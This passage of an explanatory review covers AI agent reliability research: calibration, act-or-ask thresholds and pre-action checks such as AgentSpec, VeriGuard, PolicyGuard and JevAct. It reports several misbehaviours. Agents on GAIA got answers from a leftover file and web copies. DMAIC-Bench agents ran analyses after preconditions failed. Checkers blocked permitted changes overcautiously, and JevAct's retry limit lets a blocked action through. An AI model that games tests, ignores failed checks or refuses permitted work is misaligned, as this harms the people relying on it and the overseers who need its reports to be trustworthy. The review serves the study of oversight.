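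Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has improved only on τ-bench. Even there, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside the least confident attempts raised accuracy no more than setting aside attempts at random. They identified Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. These estimates are rough because a strong agent fails only a handful of tasks in a suite of 26.

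### When to act and when to ask

Confidence is valuable because an airline can use it to decide which requests the agent should handle alone. Let c be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, L the cost of a wrong action, and q the cost of asking a member of staff, who for now always knows the answer. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)L and asking costs q, so the agent should act if (1 − c)L < q, which means

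c > 1 − q/L

If a wrong refund costs the airline $200 (L) and asking staff costs $10 (q), the agent should act without asking only when it is more than 95% likely to be right. If staff are wrong in a share h of cases, the expected cost of asking is q + hL, and the threshold falls to 1 − h − q/L. If staff are wrong 3% of the time, for example, the threshold is 92%.

With the 95% threshold, the airline refers all ten of agent A's refund decisions to staff, which costs $100. That is better than letting A act on all ten, which would cost $400 in wrong refunds. Agent B's stated confidence is also always below 95%, so at first it costs $100 too. But the airline can see from its records that B is right whenever it reports 60% confidence, and let B act on those eight requests. Staff would then handle only the other two, at a cost of $20. The airline would need many more than eight successes to be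 sure of the pattern, but it can use past results in this way to correct poor calibration. Past results can't help it separate A's good decisions from its bad ones, because A reports the same confidence for both.

The confidence an agent needs to act without asking rises quickly with the stakes. If an action could delete a database at a cost of $100,000, the agent should be more than 99.99% sure before it skips a question that costs $10 to ask. A confidence score in whole numbers from 0 to 100 is too coarse to show this, so the sensible policy is always to ask before such an action.

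Agents in the study rated their confidence after finishing the task, when a wrong refund would already have gone through. To prevent this, an airline would have to request the rating before the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, and the agent might be better or worse at judging a decision it has not yet carried out.

### Severity, and why it stays out of the average

If an agent behaves safely in 99% of tasks and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%, its safety score is 0.99. If that score were averaged with the scores for three other properties, the catastrophes would lower the agent's overall score by 0.0025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and recommend treating it as a hard limit.

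Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and each task takes the weight of its worst violation. The product is also an average, so it can hide the same catastrophes. An agent scores 0.99 whether it does severe harm in 1% of tasks or makes a trivial error in 4%. Under these weights a disaster counts only four times as much as a slip, but deleting a database can cost thousands of times as much as misfiling a document. An airline would do better to use its own costs in the formula and examine the worst cases individually.

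The severity labels are also lenient. GPT-4o scores each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts those scores as medium. A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, objects that GPT-4o's reliability as a grader had not been fully established, and Rabanser and colleagues list the same weakness.

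The broad findings are probably sound, because the differences are large. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, broke a rule in 64% of the τ-bench tasks, while Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports about 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Claude 3 Haiku still has an overall reliability of 0.70, so that score means little unless accuracy and safety are reported with it.

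### Does reliability lag behind capability?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, so developers will have to work on reliability directly. The argument has four premises:

1. The metrics capture what makes an agent dependable.
2. They measure something separate from accuracy.
3. Accuracy rose much faster than they did.
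4. The tasks and agents in the study are typical enough to support a general claim.

Several branches of engineering independently arrived at the same four concerns, which supports using the metrics to measure dependability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also point out in *New Paper* that the list was settled before the experiments were run, so the metrics could not have been picked because they showed slow progress. Giving the metrics equal weight is harder to defend. The PREreview critique notes that a bank would care much more about harmful errors than about stable running costs, and that correlated metrics could count the same strength twice.

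The reliability measures are not fully independent of accuracy. The Brier score tends to rise with accuracy, while outcome consistency can fall as an agent's accuracy goes from very low to middling. Some early models scored high on consistency because they failed the same tasks every time, which left later models less room to improve. Robustness also had little room to improve, since many agents already scored above 0.9. These effects would keep the overall score fairly flat even if agents were steadily becoming more reliable.

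How far reliability lagged behind accuracy depends on how the gains are measured. On the clean τ-bench tasks, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability of 0.81 for that model. GPT-5.5 has 79.5% and 0.89. On a 100-point scale, accuracy rose by more than twice as much as reliability. But the failure rate fell by nearly half and the gap between reliability and a perfect score fell by about 40%, so reliability lagged only slightly in relative terms. The GAIA results are stronger evidence of a lag, because Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable there than the models they replaced, although both were more accurate.

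The individual metrics support the conclusion better than the total does. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved noticeably and has worsened in some recent models, and outcome consistency is still only 0.58 to 0.84, both of which an airline would notice.

### Three objections

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would need no separate measure of reliability, since an agent that is always right is automatically consistent and can safely report 100% confidence. But they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, they estimate that in high-stakes work without supervision, reliability would stop mattering at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

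Such numbers could come from the act-or-ask threshold. If an agent's confidence doesn't help predict its errors, only its overall accuracy can guide the decision, and it should work alone only if its error rate is below q/L. When an error costs 1,000 times as much as a question, the agent needs an accuracy above 99.9%. When an error costs 100,000 times as much, it needs more than 99.999%. For a $200 refund and a $10 question, anything above 95% would be enough. The objection may therefore hold quite soon for cheap, reversible actions, but take much longer to hold for deleting databases.

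Rabanser and colleagues also concede that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line. They expect progress to slow because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability is about as hard as the one before. Newer evidence on this is mixed. In Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, GPT-6.2 Astra gave nearly the same result on every attempt, which suggests that consistency can follow from capability, at least on simple tasks without tools.

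Another objection is that variety is sometimes good. A brainstorming assistant should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that knows several routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest leaving out the trajectory metrics where variety is useful. This changes some scores very little. GPT-5.5's consistency on τ-bench, for example, goes from 0.84 to 0.83. When an agent handles refunds, the order in which it looks up the customer and the booking is much less important than whether it ever skips the identity check. A compliance test catches that omission better than a general measure of similarity.

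The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence is thin. The study used two test suites, one with 26 tasks, and a single agent design for each. Results differed sharply between the suites. For example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Results might differ again for a third kind of work or a better-designed agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test coding agents such as Claude Code.

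The Princeton team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file left in their directory or from copies on the web, and closed both routes. In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered only the paper's 15 models, none newer than May, so it had no scores for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence of how much they differ in today's best agents.

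### Do agents stop when they should?

Knowing that an action is probably wrong helps only if the agent then holds back. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested this with 97 data-analysis tasks from 15 industrial cases. DMAIC stands for define, measure, analyse, improve and control, the steps of a method that manufacturers use to reduce defects. Each step has preconditions. Before interpreting measurements from a production line, for example, an analyst has to check the gauge. It passes if

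gauge variation ≤ 30% of the total variation in the study, and distinct categories ≥ 5

where the number of distinct categories is how many levels the gauge can tell apart. If it fails, conclusions from its measurements are invalid, however good the later arithmetic.

Forty of these decision points have two versions. In the GO version, the data pass the check and the agent should continue. In the NO-GO version, the data fail and the agent should stop or take another route. Testing both versions exposes an agent that always stops, since it would get every NO-GO decision right but every GO decision wrong.

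On their first attempts, 13 models took the right route in 92% of the GO decisions (95% confidence interval 86% to 97%) and 19% of the NO-GO decisions (8% to 30%). Miscalculation explains only some of the errors. In 272 NO-GO decisions, the agent reported a diagnostic value that the scoring software confirmed, but it still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed check appears in the record before the analysis it should have prevented.

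The 19% comes from a strict rule, however, which counts any forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Peng and colleagues therefore asked certified experts in the method to audit 60 decisions, 40 NO-GO and 20 GO, made by 11 of the models. The experts read the reports without knowing which model had written them. The software had marked 32 of the 40 NO-GO decisions wrong. Of these, 17 led to reports that drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

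Weighted to represent all the NO-GO decisions that these agents reached, reports acted on invalid evidence in 47% of cases (31% to 61%). The experts' standard also narrows the difference between the two kinds of decision:

| Audited decisions | GO correct | NO-GO correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring software | 90% | 17% | 73 points |
| Experts | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The experts' figures are closer to what an employer cares about, since a factory manager acts on the report, not on a calculation in the log. Acting on invalid evidence 47% of the time is still very poor. The sample is small, though, and the experts disagreed with the answer key on four of the 20 GO decisions, so the GO figures are less certain.

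Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on NO-GO decisions but fell from 82% to 67% on GO decisions. Over the full suite of 52 NO-GO and 248 GO decisions, that is about 29 more correct NO-GO decisions and 37 fewer correct GO decisions. The new instruction is therefore worthwhile if wrongly continuing does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an error on a GO decision. The other 12 models stayed below 50% on NO-GO decisions.

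In a follow-up on 32 tasks, agents were given the rule itself, that they must not run an analysis whose precondition has failed. This raised DeepSeek-v4-pro from 19% to 44% on NO-GO decisions with almost no loss on GO decisions, but GPT-6 Astra lost 42 points on GO decisions. A team that changes an agent's instructions to make it more cautious therefore needs to retest the cases where it should go ahead.

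The failure rate also depends heavily on the setting. On 16 genetics tasks whose instructions spelled out the protocol, three OpenAI models got 62 of 72 NO-GO decisions right. When Peng and colleagues kept the thresholds but removed the consequences of failing them, correct first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24.

In some industrial tasks, an external safeguard withheld the next batch of data until the agent declared that the check had passed, but the software did not verify that declaration. In 40 of the 49 tasks that required stopping or changing course, the agent already had all the data it needed to carry on, so only its own restraint could keep it from doing so.

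## Fixed rules that check an action before it runs

In Peng and colleagues' factory tasks, software could have read the gauge result and refused to run the analysis when the gauge had failed.

A pre-action check tests a single proposed action before it takes effect. Unlike a test suite, it runs during real work, where nobody has recorded the right outcome. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, also distinguishes it from checks that come earlier or later. A check of a whole plan examines every step before the first one runs, so the agent has to produce the complete plan in advance. An airline agent can't do that when its next step depends on the customer's reply. A review afterwards can use the full trajectory, but it comes too late to stop an action such as a refund.

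### Preconditions

Many of these rules are preconditions, which are statements that must be true when an action runs. For `cancel_reservation`, the airline's policy gives

allowed = booked within 24 hours, OR airline cancelled the flight, OR business class, OR (insured AND health or weather reason)

All four are false for the gold member with the uninsured basic economy ticket, so the software blocks the call. It can read most of these facts from the database. A customer's reason for cancelling appears only in the conversation, which this kind of rule can't interpret, but her reason doesn't matter here because she has no insurance.

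The software also has to read the facts at the right moment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a record changes between an agent's decision and its action. One common safeguard gives each record a version number and blocks the action if the number has changed. In scripted tests on a real database, this safeguard blocked 80% of safe actions that followed a harmless change, such as an audit update. Checking the action's precondition instead blocked none of them, and neither method let through an unsafe action that its rules covered.

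The precondition check worked because the database tested the condition and changed the record in one operation. When the software instead read the record first and changed it in a separate step, Zheng and colleagues could force a change between the two steps. The check then let through as many unsafe actions as having no check, 45.5% of the total. A precondition also covers only the hazards someone has written into the rules, and all five that the researchers had left out got past the check.

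### The refund rule in AgentSpec and VeriGuard

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. In their main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule for the refund could look like this, where "!" means "not":

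```
rule @ineligible_refund
trigger
    cancel_reservation
check
    !booked_within_24_hours
    !cancelled_by_airline
    !business_class
    !insured_for_this_reason
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

AgentSpec responds only if every listed condition is true, so the rule lists each case the policy permits as a negated condition. Each condition is the name of a short function that the airline's programmers would write.

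The language offers four responses:

- `stop` ends the agent's whole task, so the gold member would never hear why she can't have a refund.
- `user_inspection` asks the user to approve the action. This suits a bank transfer, but it would let a customer approve her own refund.
- `invoke_action` runs a preset action, such as a transfer to staff.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it was about to break and has it plan another step. This is probably the best choice here, because the agent still has to explain the refusal.

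In tests with household-robot tasks, hand-written AgentSpec rules prevented every hazardous action in ten categories, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In tests with a coding agent that received only risky instructions, the rules flagged 333 programs. Wang and colleagues read the code and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the results are weak evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody foresaw. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules instead, 96% of the alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

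Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model turn a written policy into a Python function and a set of formal constraints. For the refund, one constraint might be that the function returns "allow" only if at least one of the four permitted cases holds. The system first looks for ambiguities, such as whether a booking made exactly 24 hours ago still qualifies. It then runs automatically generated tests. Finally, a program verifier tries to prove a statement of the form

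{P} code {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code runs, Q will be true afterwards. A test covers a handful of bookings, while a proof covers every possible booking. The finished function then runs before each action.

The proof shows only that the function meets the constraints. A model derived both the function and the constraints from the policy, so it may have misread the policy in both. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person has to confirm the constraints. This confirmation matters because models often get such translations wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

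VeriGuard can also fail while the agent is working, because it uses a model to extract the function's inputs, such as the booking time, from the agent's records. If the model misreads the booking time, the function will give the wrong verdict despite the proof. An airline can avoid this by having ordinary code read those fields from its database.

### Success, clean failure and silent failure

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three groups by outcome. A success has the intended effect. A clean failure has no effect, and the agent finds out, so it can try something else. A silent failure has the wrong effect and raises no error.

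Cancelling the gold member's ticket would be a silent failure, because the airline's tool would carry out the cancellation without reporting an error. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on τ²-bench's airline tasks were silent. Retrying after an error can't fix these failures, because no error appears. A pre-action check aims to block the wrong action before it runs and report an error instead.

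### 9,930 shell commands

Althoubi's first experiment used shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents use to run programs. The benchmark has 1,986 valid commands, taken from a collection of human-written examples and covering 482 installed programs. Althoubi altered valid commands to make four groups of 1,986 invalid commands each. One group has commands that name a program that doesn't exist, and another has commands with broken syntax. The other two have commands with options that the program doesn't have, long ones such as `--recursive` in one group and short ones such as `-r` in the other.

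Three checks run before each command. The shell's parser tests the syntax, a lookup confirms that the program exists, and a third check compares each option with those in the program's help text. Together they typically take 2.55 milliseconds once the software has stored the help text.

The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and stopped 10.0% of the valid ones. Stopping a correct action is a false block, and letting a wrong action through is a missed error. In the terms used for medical tests, the checks' sensitivity to errors was 95.8% and their specificity was 90.0%.

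The syntax and program checks caught every error in their two groups and blocked no valid commands, because each one tests the property that makes a command in its group invalid. They caught half of all the errors, but only because Althoubi put half of the errors in those two groups. If an agent mostly invents options, these checks will catch a far smaller share of its errors.

The option check caught 91.6% of the errors in each of its groups and caused all 198 false blocks. Each false block involved a real option that the software had failed to find in the help text. The 91.6% may overstate how well the check works, because Althoubi counted an option as invalid if it was missing from the help text, and the check uses the same text.

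The benchmark's errors are artificial. Althoubi also ran the check on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so this test doesn't show how many real mistakes the check would catch. Many of the benchmark's invalid commands would also have failed cleanly without the check, since a shell normally reports an error when asked to run a program that doesn't exist.

### 640 code edits

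The second experiment measured silent failures directly. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and defined the correct final version of each file in advance. To show where the change should go, some edits gave line numbers, some named a function, and others quoted the text to replace. Althoubi then shifted or re-indented the lines, as can happen when a file changes after an agent reads it but before the agent edits it.

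| How the edit finds its place | Success in altered files | Silent failure in altered files |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

If someone adds a line near the top of a file, an edit written earlier to replace lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. An edit that quotes the old text either finds it or fails without changing the file. Even in unaltered files, 12.7% of edits that identified their target by function name changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

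Exact matching is safe but often refuses edits that would have been fine. Approximate matching applies nearly all of these edits, but its silent failure rate rose to 39% when one edit changed several places. Althoubi's compromise, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next-best one. It had one silent failure in 8,320 trials but successfully applied only 51% of single edits to altered files.

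The same idea could make an airline's tools safer. A wrong reservation number may still point to a real booking, just as a wrong line number may still point to a real line. If `cancel_reservation` also required the passenger's name and the flight date, the software could compare them with the booking and refuse the cancellation if they didn't match.

### When most actions are right

About 80% of the commands in Althoubi's benchmark were invalid, and 97.5% of the full check's alarms were right. A working agent gets most of its actions right, which changes the second figure dramatically. Let w be the share of actions that are wrong, d the share of wrong actions that the check catches, and f the false-block rate. Then

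share of alarms that are right = wd / (wd + (1 − w)f)

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong. In 1,000 actions, the check stops about 19 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right. Althoubi also tested less aggressive versions:

| Version of the check | Wrong actions stopped (of 20) | Right actions stopped (of 980) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
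| All three checks | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Skips ambiguous options | 19 | 69 | 22% |
| Checks long options only | 15 | 23 | 39% |
| Syntax and program name only | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A longer task is also more likely to include a false block. If each correct action has a 10% chance of being falsely blocked, and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 correct actions is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The true figure is probably lower because all 198 false blocks came from 95 of the 482 programs, so an agent that rarely uses those programs would seldom be falsely blocked.

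A check can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. Together, the three checks wrongly block about five actions for every mistake they prevent. That is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about five times as much harm as an interruption. Deleting a database would, but mistyping a command that would have produced an error message anyway would not.

### Warnings and abstention

Althoubi suggests letting the exact checks block a command while the option check only issues a warning, so that a gap in the help text never stops a valid command. But at the same 2% error rate and with the benchmark's mix of errors, only about 12% of the warnings would be correct. Agents might learn little from such warnings, and Althoubi did not test how they respond.

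The check can also abstain, letting the action through without a verdict. Althoubi's software does this for options with one dash and several letters, because `-abc` could be one option or three. Abstaining cut the false-block rate from 10% to 7% without missing any more of the benchmark's errors. However, the benchmark contained no errors of that form, so it could not test whether abstaining lets more errors through.

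Developers also need to decide what happens when a fact is missing. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), whose *NOMOS* system turns written policies into fixed rules, point out that a rule's wording can settle this by accident. If a booking's insurance field is blank, the rule "cancel only if insured" will block the cancellation, while "do not cancel if uninsured" may let it through. The first rule is safer for refunds, provided the agent can pass the case to staff.

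### Can a cheap exact check do harm?

Althoubi's syntax check has little downside. It takes milliseconds, it stops no correct actions apart from some unusual commands, and stopping a mistake is better than letting it happen. This argument for exact checks is weaker for rules about policy.

The check may not cover the agent's mistake. If a customer has two refundable bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, every precondition holds and the action goes through, so passing the check isn't evidence that the agent chose correctly. Even so, when Reddy and colleagues added four fixed rules to the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and its pass^5 rose from 8% to 26%. The gain in success rate was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many trials. This is a large improvement for a few lines of code, but more than half of the trials still failed.

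A rule can also misstate the policy, and the software then enforces the mistake every time. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the tasks' reference solutions. The cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage rule was right in only 2 of 42. Removing the baggage rule from a larger set of five rules raised the success rate slightly.

Yu and colleagues found worse cases among rules that a model had written. One required customers to log in before the agent could use any tool, including the tools for logging in. Another was based on an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but it banned payment requests for overdue bills. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. Simple automated tests caught the login rule. Yu and colleagues caught the payment rule by replaying it on old trajectories and counting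 how often it would have stopped an agent that went on to succeed.

Both methods missed a subtler error. The airline's policy bars changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers change cabin. The model's rule blocked cabin upgrades as well. Yu and colleagues' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 of the blocks in one comparison, including the wrong ones. Finding the error required comparing the blocked actions with the policy itself.

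Finally, the agent may not recover from a block. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same rule kept blocking the agent, which failed all five trials. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two small open models on τ-bench, using a model instead of fixed rules to check each action. On retail tasks, the checker stopped 94% of one agent's rule-breaking proposals, yet the agent completed fewer than 1% of the tasks without breaking a rule. It had completed none that way without the checker, so the blocks didn't cause the problem, but they barely helped. Larger models may recover better. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, an agent with 26 billion parameters made only a third as many changes to the database with fixed rules in force, and its pass^4 rose from 21% to 34%.

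What the software tells the agent after a block makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues compared four messages on 1,839 blocks where trying again was never safe:

| Message to the agent | Agents that tried the action again |
|---|---|
| The record has changed, with a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
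| Which precondition failed, and the value that broke it | 1.6% |

The software also blocked repeat attempts, so a poor message wasted steps but did no damage. For the gold member's refund, a useful message would state that the ticket is basic economy, three days old and uninsured. The agent could then give her those reasons instead of trying to cancel again.

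## Checks that read the policy and the conversation

A fixed rule can check the gold member's cabin class and booking time in the airline's database. Other conditions in the same policy have no database field, so they can be checked only by reading the conversation. For example, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making any change to a booking. It must also ask whether she wants travel insurance before making a new booking.

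Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found 43 separate requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy. Software can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the arguments of the proposed call alone. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on data from an earlier lookup. Ten of those 29 need only the data, which ordinary code can fetch. For the remaining 19, or 44% of the 43 requirements, a check has to read the conversation.

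### Identical calls, opposite verdicts

Suppose the agent makes the same `book_reservation` call, with the same flight, passenger and credit card, in two conversations. In the first, the customer has seen the full price and said yes. In the second, she is still asking what the flight costs. The policy allows only the first call. A check that reads only the call must give the same verdict both times, so it will be wrong in one of them.

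Kang and colleagues also derive how much accuracy such a check loses. Let A be the proposed call, H the history of the conversation and lookups, and p the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. If a check estimates this probability from A alone, its average squared error is at least

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

where E is an average over all calls. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is how much p varies between histories that lead to the same call, and it is the cost of not seeing the history. If the customer has confirmed in half of the conversations that lead to a certain call, and nothing else matters, the best estimate from the call alone is 50%, with a squared error of 0.25. A check that reads the conversation could bring this down to zero. The proof concerns only what information is available, so a model may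 still misread the conversation.

### How PolicyGuard works

Before the agent starts work, a language model prepares PolicyGuard's checklists. It sorts the tools into those that change records and those that only read them, then writes a checklist from the policy for each tool that changes something. Another pass by a model compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them. The list for `book_reservation` includes these items:

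- Every payment method is in the customer's profile.
- The agent offered travel insurance, and the customer answered yes or no.
- The customer confirmed after seeing a full summary of the booking.

When the agent calls a tool that would change the airline's records, PolicyGuard holds the call and gives it to a model, along with the conversation, the checklist and the full policy. The model marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. A block comes with one to three sentences telling the agent what is missing and what to do next, such as asking the insurance question. The model's instructions are to rely on data returned by tools, not on the customer's claims.

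The checklist is only advisory, so the model can pass a call despite an unmet item if the policy doesn't require it. This is a sensible precaution because the generated checklists contained mistakes. Kang and colleagues compared them with the policy by hand and found that the checklists covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, eight partly and one not at all. The missing requirement bars a change of cabin once the passenger has flown any part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy.

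### Fifty airline tasks

Kang and colleagues tested three agents on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, running each task four times. The same model served as agent and checker. They compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, a rule-based system from IBM Research. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code that runs before each tool call. Langflow, a tool for building agents, also offers ToolGuard as a trial feature, according to its *Policies (Beta)*.

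| Agent | pass^4, no check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard raised pass^4, the share of tasks that succeed in all four trials, by 12, 6 and 12 points. ToolGuard lowered it by 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent reliably completed one more of the 24 tasks that call for a refusal, but only 5 of the 26 that require a change, down from 13. ToolGuard blocked 205 of its 261 attempted changes, 203 of them in tasks where the customer was entitled to some change. Not all 203 were false blocks, since an agent may try to make a permitted change before the customer has confirmed it, but the agent often failed to recover after being blocked.

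ToolGuard may have done poorly in this test partly because the researchers gave its code no conversation history. The same three researchers write in a later paper that ToolGuard can use that history.

PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from refusals. With it, all three agents passed all 24 refusal tasks, up from 18, 23 and 18. On the 26 tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 and Gemini at 6, while Claude rose from 13 to 15. Refusals are also easier for a checker to improve, because one that blocked every change could score up to 48% on this suite, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored without a check. Comparing checkers therefore requires separate scores for the two kinds of task.

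Kang and colleagues' test without dialogue shows how misleading the combined score can be. They used a version of PolicyGuard that has the policy but no checklist, and removed the messages between the agent and the customer. On the tasks that require a change, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 26% to zero in 104 trials. It still passed 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, so its overall pass^4 was 46%, the same as with no checker. The drop shows that the checker needs the conversation. This is unsurprising, because a checker that requires a confirmation can't find one when the customer's messages are missing.

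Removing the policy text while keeping the checklist and the dialogue reduced performance less. Success on tasks that require a change fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, and the share of blocked calls rose from 44% to 60%. But Kang and colleagues also made the checklist binding in this version, so any unmet item forced a block. Some of the loss may come from that stricter rule rather than the missing text.

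Reading the conversation causes new false blocks. In one task, Gemini's checker rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer had not given the literal word "yes" as the answer. Gemini passed this task in all four trials without a checker and in only one of four with it. The checker can also accept false claims from the agent. In a conversation with Claude, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the airline's payment software caught the mistake.

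The gains of 12, 6 and 12 percentage points amount to six, three and six of the 50 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2 to 24 points for GPT-5.4 and 0 to 26 for Gemini. Across the three agents, PolicyGuard led to 20 tasks gained and five lost. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), though the count covers the same 50 tasks three times, once per agent. On τ²-bench's retail and telecom tasks, PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by only one task out of 114 in each set.

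### JevAct, a gate with a limited number of retries

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which divides the checking between code and a model. It handles each step of the agent's work in four stages:

1. Propose. The agent writes its next message or tool call.
2. Trigger. JevAct selects a check if the agent is about to change a record or, in telecom, give up on the customer's problem. Everything else goes ahead.
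3. Check. Code and a model look for violations.
4. Commit or revise. If the check passes, the action runs. Otherwise, JevAct discards it and asks the agent to try again, with a note on what was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 writes the checks in advance from the policy. For each tool that changes a record, it writes yes-or-no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and a Python function for anything that involves arithmetic or dates. For the gold member's ticket, the function would calculate that she booked 72 hours ago and report that no ground for cancellation applies. One question is whether the agent listed the cancellation details and the customer then said yes.

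The questions go to Kev, a decision model that gives a probability for each fixed answer without writing text. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. For airline and telecom tools that change records, the researchers also dropped any question that Kev confidently counted as violated on more than 10% of a tool's past calls. They reasoned that real violations are rare, so a question violated that often is probably flawed.

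JevAct makes an agent revise a proposed change to a record at most twice, and a decision to give up at most once. After that, the agent's next proposal runs unchecked. This limit prevents endless loops, but it means JevAct can't guarantee compliance. If the agent kept trying to cancel the gold member's ticket, the third attempt would go through. An airline could avoid this by always blocking an action when code finds a violation in its records, and applying the limit only to the model's judgments.

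The results vary widely between the three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Agents | pass^3 rose | pass^3 fell | pass@3 rose | pass@3 fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| τ²-bench airline | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Function calling | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

In telecom, where agents often give up before trying every repair, pass^3 rose by 16.9 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 39.5% to 80.7%. In airline, the change in pass^3 ranged from a loss of four points (two tasks) to a gain of ten (five tasks).

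The function-calling tasks come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They have no written policy, so JevAct used general checks, such as whether the user had asked for the action. pass^3 rose by between 0.1 and 9.6 points, but for five agents pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three trials, fell by between 0.2 and 3.6 points. Those five became more consistent but solved slightly fewer tasks overall, which is a good trade for an airline.

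### Was it the checker?

These comparisons test the whole arrangement, including the code, the model, the feedback and the extra attempts. An agent might improve simply because something made it look again. *Think Before You Act* tests this on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one trial per task:

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No check | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
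| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Full JevAct | 72.0% |

GPT-4.1 did no better with a second check, and code alone produced most of the improvement. The full system scored four points higher than code alone, but that is a difference of two tasks in a single run, which is weak evidence that the model adds anything here.

For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back once raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did. Sending back random changes at JevAct's usual rate worked equally well, so the checker's verdicts may have added nothing here.

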